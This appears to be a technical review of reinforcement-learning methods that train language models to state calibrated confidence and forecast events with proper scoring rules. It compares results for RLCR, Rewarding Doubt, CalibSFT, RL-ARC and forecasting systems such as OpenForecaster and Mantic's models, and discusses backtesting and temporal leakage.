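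A developer can also make the reward itself improper by adding terms to it. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) adds a bonus proportional to 4q(1 − q), which is largest at q = 0.5, to stop the stated confidence q from collapsing onto 0 or 1. Adding this bonus to the Brier reward with a weight of 0.1 lowers the best report for a 90% chance from 0.9 to 0.79. A variant in the same paper rewards distance from the group's average confidence, so the reward depends on the other responses, as in the survey example.

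### KL penalties, probability floors and clipping

A KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, also changes the best report. Suppose a model, before training, gives an event with a 70% chance a probability of 0.9 in 95% of its responses and 0.7 in the rest. Under the Brier reward, stating 0.7 scores 0.04 higher on average. Training to the optimum under the penalty multiplies the original odds of stating 0.7 by exp(0.04/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.001 the model almost always states 0.7, and with β = 0.01 it does so 74% of the time. With β = 0.1 it does so only 7% of the time, so a strong penalty preserves the model's original overconfidence.

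The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers use the penalty because a policy may exploit errors in a learned model of human preferences. A scoring rule applied to resolved events uses no such model, so the case for the penalty is weaker. Turtel et al. and Ye et al. both trained without it. Bereket and Leskovec used a penalty coefficient of 0.001 in the CRISPR runs and still obtained calibrated forecasts from three of the four algorithms.

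Limits on stated probabilities affect the incentive only for very rare or nearly certain events. Turtel and colleagues restrict stated probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999. If the model's estimate is within that range, reporting it honestly is still uniquely optimal. If the estimate is outside the range, the model cannot gain by exaggerating, but the scoring gives it no incentive to distinguish a chance of 1 in 2,000 from one of 1 in 20,000.

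In their log-score runs, Ye and colleagues applied the floor only to the probability of the outcome that occurred, and they prove that this makes the score improper. If an event has a 0.05% chance, stating 0 scores the same as the honest report when the event happens, because the floor raises both probabilities to 0.1%. When the event does not happen, stating 0 scores slightly higher. For yes-or-no events, stating 0 scores higher on average than the honest report at any chance below about 0.27%. The gain is less than 0.001 per question, so it would hardly matter for most forecasts, but it could matter for a model that forecasts rare disasters.

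Clipping the policy update, a separate technique, limits how much the probabilities of responses can change when an algorithm reuses the same responses for several updates. This slows training without changing where it settles. In Bereket and Leskovec's artificial task, reducing the clipping threshold from 0.2 to 0.001 left the ECE at 0.239 with the division and 0.005 without it. Gao and colleagues also found in simulations that clipping barely changed where training settles.

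### Do all proper rules train the same forecaster?

If the algorithm preserves the incentive, the choice between strictly proper rules should not matter in theory, since the same report is best under all of them. But training stops after a limited number of steps, and the rules differ in how strongly they reward small improvements at different probabilities. To test whether this matters, Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with five rules, using the same data, settings and number of steps for each. Each run had 200 steps of 32 questions, less than one pass through the training set, so the model had little opportunity to memorise outcomes.

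They then sampled five forecasts for each of the 965 held-out questions. The event happened in 28.5% of these. Always stating 0.285 would give a Brier score of 0.285 × 0.715 = 0.204, which serves as a baseline:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 0.285 | 0.204 | −0.598 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Untrained model | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Trained with log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
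| Trained with Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Trained with spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Trained with Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Trained with Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Training with each of the five rules improved the Brier score by a statistically significant amount. The untrained model beat the base rate by 0.018, and the models trained with the log and Brier scores beat it by 0.039, more than twice as much. Calibration improved far more than discrimination, which rose only from 0.725 to between 0.735 and 0.751.

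The model trained with Beta(8,8) did worst, as the rule's shape would suggest, because the rule hardly penalises errors at low probabilities, where many of these forecasts belong. It had the worst score of the five trained models even under Beta(8,8) itself. Training on a rule therefore doesn't guarantee the best result by that rule, and a rule that gives a clear signal across the whole range of probabilities may train a model better.

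Turtel and colleagues also divided the improvement into bias, information and noise, using a statistical method that two of them had helped to develop. Bias is a tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that tracks what happens, and noise is the part that does not. The method fits a model to the forecasts, so these figures are estimates. Each is a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score, and a negative number means that this component got worse:

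| Trained with | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

For the first four rules, more than half of the estimated improvement came from reducing bias. The trained models stated low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, so they seem to have learned that most such questions resolve to "no". A statistical correction afterwards could have achieved some of this. The gains in information, which are harder to obtain that way, were at most 3.7%.

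The comparison of all five rules used one training run per rule, so chance could explain small differences. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each. The average Brier score was 0.1651 for the log-trained models and 0.1662 for the Brier-trained ones, and the average AUROC was identical, so the Brier rule's small lead in the table disappeared. The log-trained models remained better calibrated on average, with an ECE of 0.043 against 0.066. The Brier-trained models still had more information, and the log-trained ones less noise.

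This difference could matter to developers, because combining several responses removes noise but does not add information. In the five-rule comparison, taking the median of five responses improved the Brier score by 0.0038 for the Brier-trained model and by 0.0026 for the log-trained one. A developer might therefore prefer the log score when acting on single forecasts and the Brier score when combining many. But the evidence comes from one model and one set of news questions, and Turtel and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each rule. The runs also used different amounts of computation, because average response length ranged from 363 tokens with the spherical score to 2,692 with Beta(8,8).

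## How well does it work on questions with known answers?

Damani and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score. They compared this method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), with training on the correctness reward alone.

### Factual questions

Both runs started from the same pretrained Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third included one, and a third included neither. The model could find some answers in the text but had to rely on memory for others, so its confidence should vary between questions. Under RLCR, it wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

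The tests used 1,000 new HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and six other datasets on trivia, science, common sense and mathematics:

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, others | ECE, others | AUROC, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
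| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness-only model got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.37, which is what it would get by stating 100% every time. RLCR removed almost all of this calibration error. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.9 percentage points, well within the margin of error of about 3 points. On the other datasets, RLCR roughly halved the pretrained model's ECE to 0.21, which is still large.

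When the log score replaced the Brier score, accuracy on HotpotQA was 59.5%, the ECE was 0.07, and the model showed no sign of giving up on hard questions. The results also depended on the starting model. For OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.38 after correctness-only training and 0.09 after RLCR. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.36 after correctness-only training and 0.23 after RLCR, so most of the error remained.

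### Mathematics

For mathematics, Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 Big-Math problems with numerical answers. The RLCR model's analyses of its own solutions were generic, so they also tried a supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning. They had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write analyses of 500 of the pretrained model's solutions, without confidence scores, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the results.

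| Model | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | Accuracy, others | ECE, others | AUROC, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Correctness reward only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| The same, with a changed prompt | 72.5% | 0.09 | 0.75 | 49.8% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

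The warm-up gave the best calibration and discrimination, but it lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points on the five non-mathematical datasets. Damani and colleagues read the model's responses and found that it often worked out the right answer but then wrote an apparently random number in the answer field. When they added a prompt instruction not to put numbers there unless the question was about mathematics, most of the lost accuracy returned.

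Much of the warm-up's advantage in confidence on those datasets disappeared at the same time. ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.21 and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62. A number given in answer to a trivia question is easy to recognise as wrong, so some of the model's apparent skill at spotting its errors may have come from such answers.

### The reward or the reasoning?

RLCR changes the reward and also makes the model reason about its uncertainty. To separate the two effects, Damani and colleagues tested both HotpotQA models with and without the written analysis:

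| Model | Analysis | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, others | Average tokens, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | no | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
| Correctness reward only | yes | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| RLCR | no | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| RLCR | yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

Asking the correctness-only model for an analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA by 0.03. Changing the reward lowered it by 0.28, even when neither model wrote an analysis. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, although the analysis also helped.

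The RLCR model in this comparison wrote analyses throughout training and left them out only in the test, so the comparison does not show how well a model would do if it had never been trained to write them. Damani and colleagues did train a model with the same reward and no analysis on an artificial task, guessing which of five options a random source would produce next. The ECE was 0.02, but that task requires little more than counting.

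They also checked whether the analyses contained useful information, by training other models to predict from the RLCR model's text whether its answer was right. For comparison, they trained similar models on the correctness-only model's text, which had no analyses. With 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, the models given analyses predicted better. With 7 billion parameters, the two did about equally well, probably because a more capable model can find the weak points of a solution without an analysis.

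### Comparison with a separate classifier

A developer could leave the correctness-only model as it is and train a second model to judge its answers. Damani and colleagues did this with another copy of the 7-billion-parameter model. It read each question and response and learned, under the log loss, to give the probability that the answer was right. They also trained a linear probe, a much simpler predictor that reads only the correctness-only model's final internal state. Each cell gives the ECE and then the AUROC:

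| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA | Others, after HotpotQA | Maths | Others, after maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | 0.07, 0.66 | 0.24, 0.58 | 0.10, 0.78 | 0.33, 0.55 |
| Linear probe | 0.10, 0.55 | 0.38, 0.53 | 0.13, 0.65 | 0.30, 0.53 |
| RLCR | 0.03, 0.69 | 0.21, 0.68 | 0.10, 0.67 | 0.25, 0.60 |

On questions like those in training, the classifier nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA and separated right from wrong answers better than RLCR did in mathematics. So good calibration in a familiar domain does not require reinforcement learning, though the classifier requires running a second large model. On unfamiliar subjects, RLCR had the higher AUROC in both experiments.

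Lee and Lee (2026) found the same pattern in *RL-ARC* when they trained Qwen models on mathematics. For Qwen3-8B, a separate confidence estimator had a higher AUROC than RLCR on mathematics (0.83 against 0.76) but a lower one on other subjects (0.57 against 0.66).

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR might transfer better. The model reasons about its uncertainty, its confidence has to keep adapting as its answers improve during training, and it can use the same internal representations to solve a problem and judge the solution. When they removed the written analysis, the ECE on other datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26, which supports the first reason. They did not test the other two separately.

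### Training only the confidence

SaySelf, a method that Tianyang Xu and colleagues published in 2024, already used a scoring rule in reinforcement learning. According to Tan and colleagues, the model first learned from examples whose confidence levels came from measured rates of correct answers, then trained on a reward based on the Brier score. The method aimed mainly to improve the model's confidence estimates, and secondarily its accuracy.

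In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni and colleagues used the log score to train only the model's confidence, which it stated on a scale from 0 to 10. To avoid infinite penalties, they treated a 0 as a probability of 0.001 and a 10 as 0.999. Before rescaling, a wrong answer scored −6.9 with a confidence of 10 and −2.3 with a 9. On a right answer, a 10 scored only about 0.1 more than a 9. A 10 therefore has a higher expected score than a 9 only if the answer has at least a 98% chance of being right.

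They trained on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and counted an answer as right if it overlapped sufficiently with the reference answer. The following methods all used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, before training | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Average probability of the answer tokens | 0.316 | 0.780 |
| Agreement among ten reasoned answers | 0.113 | 0.821 |
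| Trained probe of the internal state | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Stated number, after Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 |

Accuracy stayed at 63%. The untrained model mostly stated numbers of 8 or more, while the trained model used a much wider range. The trained model's stated number separated right answers from wrong ones better than sampling ten answers did, and it took only a few extra tokens to produce. The probe was about equally well calibrated, which fits the idea that the model already had the relevant information and learned to express it.

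The method also worked on four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, but less evenly. The ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.03 for a newer Llama model and from 0.53 to 0.15 for the smallest Qwen model. Trained probes had a lower ECE on all four. Bani-Harouni and colleagues expect similar results from larger models, but lacked the computing power to test them.

A similar approach worked less well for Damani and colleagues. They took the model trained for correctness on HotpotQA and used the Brier score to train only its analysis and confidence. The ECE was 0.08, but the AUROC was 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR. They suspect that the correctness-only model was a poor starting point because its outputs had become less varied.

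### Why some models stay confident

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) develop a similar explanation in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They sampled ten responses per question from each of three models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and wrong answers also got high confidences. When they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLCR, the ECE fell but the AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

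Reinforcement learning can only reinforce numbers that the model actually writes. In the simplest case, the push towards a number is

probability of writing it × (its expected reward − the average reward).

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes 0.9 in 99% of its responses and 0.3 in the other 1%. The expected Brier reward is −0.57 for 0.9 and −0.21 for 0.3. The push towards 0.3 is how often the model writes it times how far its reward exceeds the model's average, which is 0.01 × 0.356 = 0.0036. If the model wrote each number half the time, the push would be 0.09, or 25 times as strong. With the original 99-to-1 split, 92% of groups of eight sampled responses would not contain 0.3.

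The model can still lower its ECE by shifting probability among the few numbers it already uses, for instance from 0.95 to 0.8 on all questions, but this doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

The training algorithm may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues describe a version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, which can favour extreme reports. This division is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Damani and colleagues removed it and their Qwen3-8B model also kept much of its error on HotpotQA.

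Wang and colleagues' remedy is CalibSFT, a round of supervised fine-tuning that teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses to each question. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the share of responses that were right and the response's own result, 1 or 0. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right responses get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target is 0.6, the model's success rate on that question. They then select equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that low and medium confidences are no longer rare.

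Across 16 benchmarks, this preparation improved calibration and discrimination for five training methods, including RLCR and Rewarding Doubt, while accuracy stayed similar. SaySelf trains in the same order, with supervised examples first and a scoring rule afterwards. Damani and colleagues' warm-up in mathematics also raised AUROC, from 0.67 to 0.78, although its examples contained no confidence scores.

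### Repeating RLCR and adding a second confidence

Lee and Lee trained three models on Big-Math problems with RLCR and with a modified reward, RL-ARC. They tested them on six mathematics benchmarks and on six benchmarks from other subjects:

| Starting model | Reward | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, others | AUROC, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
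| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Llama-8B (distilled) | Correctness only | 59.5% | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Llama-8B (distilled) | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
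| Llama-8B (distilled) | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.64 |

RLCR again reduced calibration error for every model, in mathematics and other subjects. Its AUROC on Qwen3-8B was also well above that of the correctness-only model, unlike in Wang and colleagues' experiment. But it lowered the Llama model's accuracy in mathematics by 7 percentage points, far more than in the original experiments. Concern about such losses has led to methods that handle accuracy and calibration separately. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that one of them, DCPO, optimises the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens separately because the updates for the two goals can conflict.

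Two of the six benchmarks in the mathematics averages have only 30 problems each, too few for a reliable ECE. On new problems from Big-Math itself, the Qwen2.5 model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.32 after correctness-only training.

RL-ARC asks the model for two numbers, its confidence a in the answer and its confidence r in the reasoning. With the weights that Lee and Lee chose, the reward is

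right answer: 1 − (1 − a)² − 0.4(a − r)²
wrong answer: −a² − 0.15r².

The added terms discourage high confidence in an answer when confidence in its reasoning is low, and high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. They also make the reward slightly improper. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest at a = 0.67 and r = 0.58. For any chance strictly between 0 and 1, the answer confidence that maximizes expected reward is too low by less than 0.03. Since these models tend to be overconfident on new subjects, this bias could account for part of RL-ARC's lower ECE.

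This explanation can't account for everything. When Lee and Lee kept only the added term for wrong answers, the ECE on other subjects was 0.15, lower than with both terms. With that term alone, r no longer affects the best value of a, so the incentive for the answer confidence is the same as in RLCR. The model may have learned to write low numbers for one confidence and done the same for the other, or the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

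They also randomly reassigned RL-ARC's stated confidences among the questions to test how much the model's confidence depended on the individual question. On other subjects, the ECE of the Qwen2.5 model rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, compared with 0.50 for the correctness-only model. Most of the improvement therefore came from stating lower confidence overall, not from stating lower confidence specifically on doubtful answers. The model's AUROC of 0.54 supports this. Qwen3-8B's confidence was more informative, with an AUROC of 0.69.

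### Consistency across responses

Damani and colleagues added up RLCR's confidences in competing answers to the same question. The sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA and tended to be higher on other datasets, but they were still much closer to 1 than the correctness-only model's sums.

The reward scores each confidence separately, so this coherence is a by-product of training. A sum of 1 is only a partial test, since a model could also reach it by giving 0.8 to a wrong answer and 0.2 to the right one.

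The stated confidence was also fairly steady when Damani and colleagues had the model repeat only its analysis of a fixed answer. It varied noticeably more when they sampled 16 complete responses. Some of that extra variation is appropriate, because different answers to a question can deserve different confidences.

If the confidences are informative, they can help choose among several responses. In a weighted vote, each response counts in proportion to its stated confidence. For example, if three responses are "Lyon" with a confidence of 0.2 each and two are "Paris" with 0.6 each, Lyon wins a simple majority vote, but Paris wins the weighted vote by 1.2 to 0.6. Averaged over seven datasets, weighted voting was more accurate than both a simple majority vote and taking the single most confident response. It requires sampling several responses, but no second model.

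### New subjects, formats and ways of asking

RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 outside HotpotQA conceals errors in opposite directions. The table below shows the results of Damani and colleagues for the HotpotQA-trained models on each of the other datasets. The last column gives the Brier score of a forecaster who knows only the RLCR model's overall accuracy on a dataset and states it for every answer:

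| Dataset | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR | Brier, RLCR | Brier, stating the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
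| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

On CommonsenseQA, 91% of the answers were right, so most of the error must come from underconfidence. On SimpleQA, 12% were right, so most of the error must come from overconfidence. The model seems to have learned a level of confidence suited to its training questions and adjusted it too little for much easier or harder subjects.

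The correctness-only model was better calibrated on CommonsenseQA, but only because it always stated between 85% and 100%, which happened to match its accuracy there. Lee and Lee's results on GSM8K show the same effect. Both models got about nine in ten problems right, and the correctness-only Qwen2.5 model had an ECE of 0.10, against 0.24 for RLCR.

RLCR clearly beat the forecaster in the last column only on TriviaQA. On average, that forecaster's Brier score would be 0.17, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. The comparison favours the forecaster, because RLCR had no information about its accuracy on a new dataset. But it shows that RLCR's probabilities mostly failed to reflect how hard each subject was. RLCR's AUROC was above 0.7 on four of the six datasets, so within a subject it often gave correct answers higher probabilities than incorrect ones. A developer with some graded questions from a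 new subject could use them to correct the overall level of the probabilities. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that adapting RLCR models at test time lowers their Brier scores further, including on subjects unlike those in training.

Rewarding Doubt transferred just as unevenly. After training the Llama model on TriviaQA, Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested it on two sets of multiple-choice questions. On medical exam questions, the ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, the ECE barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.29, although the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

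Another test used questions with several right answers, and the model gave a separate confidence for each answer. Training on single-answer trivia reduced ECE on these questions from 0.53 to 0.18, while training on the multiple-answer format itself reduced it to about 0.1. Some of what the model learned from single-answer trivia therefore carried over, but training on the new format helped more.

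There is less evidence about new ways of asking for confidence. Damani and colleagues tested RLCR models with the instructions used in training, apart from the changes already described. Leaving out the analysis raised the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09, and adding one line to the prompt changed the mathematics model's accuracy and confidence. Neither test shows whether a model would give a consistent number if someone asked "How sure are you?" in the middle of a conversation, or asked for the chance that the answer was wrong.

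These experiments also don't show what happens to the answer probability when a model is trained with a scoring rule. Damani and colleagues, like Lee and Lee, tested answer probabilities as a measure of confidence only in models trained on correctness alone. The closest evidence for a model trained with a scoring rule comes from the voting experiment, where Damani and colleagues also weighted RLCR's responses by the average probability of their tokens. This gave less accurate results than weighting them by the stated confidence. But the comparison used whole responses, including their reasoning, and measured accuracy rather than calibration, so it doesn't show whether the probability of an answer matched how often that answer was right.

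## How well does it work on real-world forecasting?

A model may be 90% confident in its answer to a trivia question because the answer was in its training data. To give a good probability for an election held after that data ends, it has to use evidence and general knowledge, such as how often incumbents win. Events after the training data ends are therefore the cleanest test of whether training with a scoring rule produces predictions.

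### Training on events that have already happened

Waiting for events to resolve would make training very slow, so most developers use events that resolved after the model's training data ended. They give the model a past date and the evidence available by then, and immediately score its forecast against the known outcome. Forecasters call this backtesting.

Backtesting fails if information from after the chosen date reaches the model, a problem called temporal leakage. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish feature leakage, where the evidence contains later information, from parametric leakage, where the model's training data already contained the outcome.

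Ordinary search engines make feature leakage hard to prevent. Chandak and colleagues, drawing on work by Daniel Paleka and others, point out that publishers edit articles after publication and that search rankings can reflect later events. They instead used monthly snapshots of news sites from the Common Crawl archive, and gave the model only articles from at least a month before a question resolved.

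The questions can also give away their answers. Chandak and colleagues had one language model write up to three questions about each of about 248,000 news articles, and had another check the questions, choose the best and remove hints. More than 40% of the chosen questions contained the answer, despite instructions not to include it. Rewriting or rejecting questions fixed about 90% of these cases, and a text search caught the rest. About 52,000 of the 745,000 questions passed all the filters.

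Leaks can make a model's forecasts worse as well as inflate its test scores, because a scoring rule rewards the model for relying on them. Suppose many training questions name a candidate for a post. In half of them, the question writer named her because the article said she had won. In the other half, the named candidate wins 30% of the time. If the model can't tell the two halves apart, the probability that scores best on average is 0.65, which is 0.35 too high for questions without a leak. Chandak and colleagues found that training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 30,000 unfiltered questions made its forecasts worse. Training on 30,000 questions with leaks removed improved them, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved them even more.

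Parametric leakage is harder to rule out when a model's pretraining data is unknown. Qwen3 has no official cutoff date, and its own outputs most often put the cutoff at October 2023 or June 2024. Chandak and colleagues trained it on questions that resolved between January 2024 and April 2025. Its pretraining data may therefore have included some of the answers, and the reward would then have favoured confident recall. The test questions date from May to August 2025, after the model's release, so memorised answers cannot explain the test results.

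Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built a shared environment for backtesting. It combines 1,568 events from Polymarket, a site where people bet on outcomes, with 18.8 million dated news articles. An agent, here a language model that can use tools, returns to each event on several past dates. It can run calculations and search for and read articles dated on or before that day. The 230 test events all began and ended between March and May 2026, after the last training event closed. An article with the wrong date could still reveal later information to the agent. The dates come from the articles' own metadata or, failing that, from the time when the archive collected them.

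Training on live questions avoids leakage because the outcomes aren't yet known when the model answers. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects about 500 questions every evening, such as whether the next day's highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. The agent searches the web and states a probability. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the Brier rewards and updates the model.

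On average, 36% of the questions had no available outcome at that point, and the system dropped them, so the model learns how likely events are among questions whose outcomes were available in time. The model could also look up prediction market prices, which Han and colleagues did not block. A model that learned to find and copy these prices would improve its Brier score without learning to weigh evidence itself.

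### What the trained systems achieved

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Turtel and others, is an early large experiment. According to Han and colleagues, it trained a 14-billion-parameter model on over 110,000 resolved Polymarket events, using the negative Brier score as the reward and news that the developers had collected in advance. On 1,265 held-out questions, the combined forecasts of seven runs had a Brier score of 0.190, with an uncertainty range of 0.178 to 0.203, and an ECE of 0.062. Always stating 0.5 would score 0.25, but this is a weak baseline. Most forecasting questions of this kind resolve to "no", so stating the base rate would do better.

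Chandak and colleagues rewarded correctness as well as the Brier score, which kept their model, OpenForecaster-8B, from answering "Unknown" to hard questions. It had a better Brier score on 302 test questions than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times larger. It was also more accurate than a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, though some other large models were more accurate still. Its calibration also improved on three question sets that don't involve forecasting, covering obscure facts, expert science and general knowledge. Training only on open-ended questions did not improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, so the final training set included 2,000 of these.

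In FutureWorld, Han and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days and tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier score and ECE generally improved from day to day, with gains in most subject areas. Because training lasted only eight days and the questions were about the following day, the results are limited evidence about longer-range forecasts.

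The British forecasting company Mantic trained a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions, using research that other agents had done. It described the results in March 2026 in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Mantic tested the model on a 2025 Metaculus tournament, which used a log score rescaled so that always stating 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general models at the time. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to what actually happened rose from 0.65 to 0.69. Always stating 18.8%, the share of "yes" outcomes in the previous tournament, scored 22.3, which corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.58.

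Mantic's next model did its own research. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), published in November, explains that suitable public questions had run short. Of about 848,000 numerical questions that resolved on three large platforms in 2026, only about 3,900 remained after Mantic removed duplicates, trivial questions and questions about sports, weather and cryptocurrency prices. Mantic therefore generated 45,000 questions from news, a method it compares to *Future-as-Label* (2026), in which Turtel and others also used real outcomes as the training signal. The starting model was Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion at a time, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

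The reward was not a pure scoring rule. To reduce the noise from single outcomes, Mantic mixed the log score with the expected log score under a reference forecast, which came from a group of frontier models. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, the reference forecast is 60%, and both parts of the reward have a weight of one half. The expected reward for stating q is then

0.65 ln q + 0.35 ln(1 − q),

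so the best report is 0.65, halfway between the true chance and the reference. The part of the reward that depends on chance is half as large, and a given difference between two reports stands out after about a quarter as many questions. The price is that the number becomes partly a prediction of what other models would say. If the reference is good, this is probably a sensible bargain, but any error that the frontier models share passes into the trained model.

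Mantic tested the model on 200 held-out numerical questions with forecast dates after September 15, 2026, the starting model's cutoff date. It was about as accurate as Fable 5.2, a frontier model from Anthropic, at medium effort, and cost a fifteenth as much per forecast. This is the company's own evaluation, and some of the questions came from its own platform.

### Finding evidence and using it

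A forecast can be poor because the agent missed an important article or because it drew the wrong conclusion from what it found. Ye and colleagues separate the two in their analysis of ALPHABET, an agent that learns to search and to forecast at once. Let q be the chance of an event given all the news available on the forecast date, h its chance given only what the agent found, and p the stated probability. The loss compared with an ideal forecaster is the sum of an information gap, between q and h, and a reporting gap, between h and p. Under the Brier score for yes-or-no events, each gap is an average squared difference:

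average (q − p)² = average (q − h)² + average (h − p)².

Suppose the full archive supports 90% for half of the questions and 50% for the other half, but the agent finds nothing that distinguishes the two halves. The evidence it has found then supports 70% for every question, so the information gap is 0.2² = 0.04. If the agent states 80%, the reporting gap is 0.1² = 0.01, and the total is 0.05.

The reporting gap includes more than poor calibration. If the agent finds the decisive articles but ignores them and states 70% every time, it is perfectly calibrated and its information gap is now zero, but its reporting gap is 0.04.

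Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events. The model forecast each event on several dates, about four on average, and received a Brier reward for each forecast. They tested it on the 230 later events in Forecast-Dojo and on 343 questions from FutureX, another forecasting benchmark. These Brier scores again add up the squared errors over all the options:

| Forecaster | Accuracy, Forecast-Dojo | Brier, Forecast-Dojo | Accuracy, FutureX | Brier, FutureX |
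|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| With a guided research procedure, untrained | 45.8% | 0.671 | 51.1% | 0.592 |
| Trained with the OpenForecaster method | 42.8% | 0.765 | 52.6% | 0.583 |
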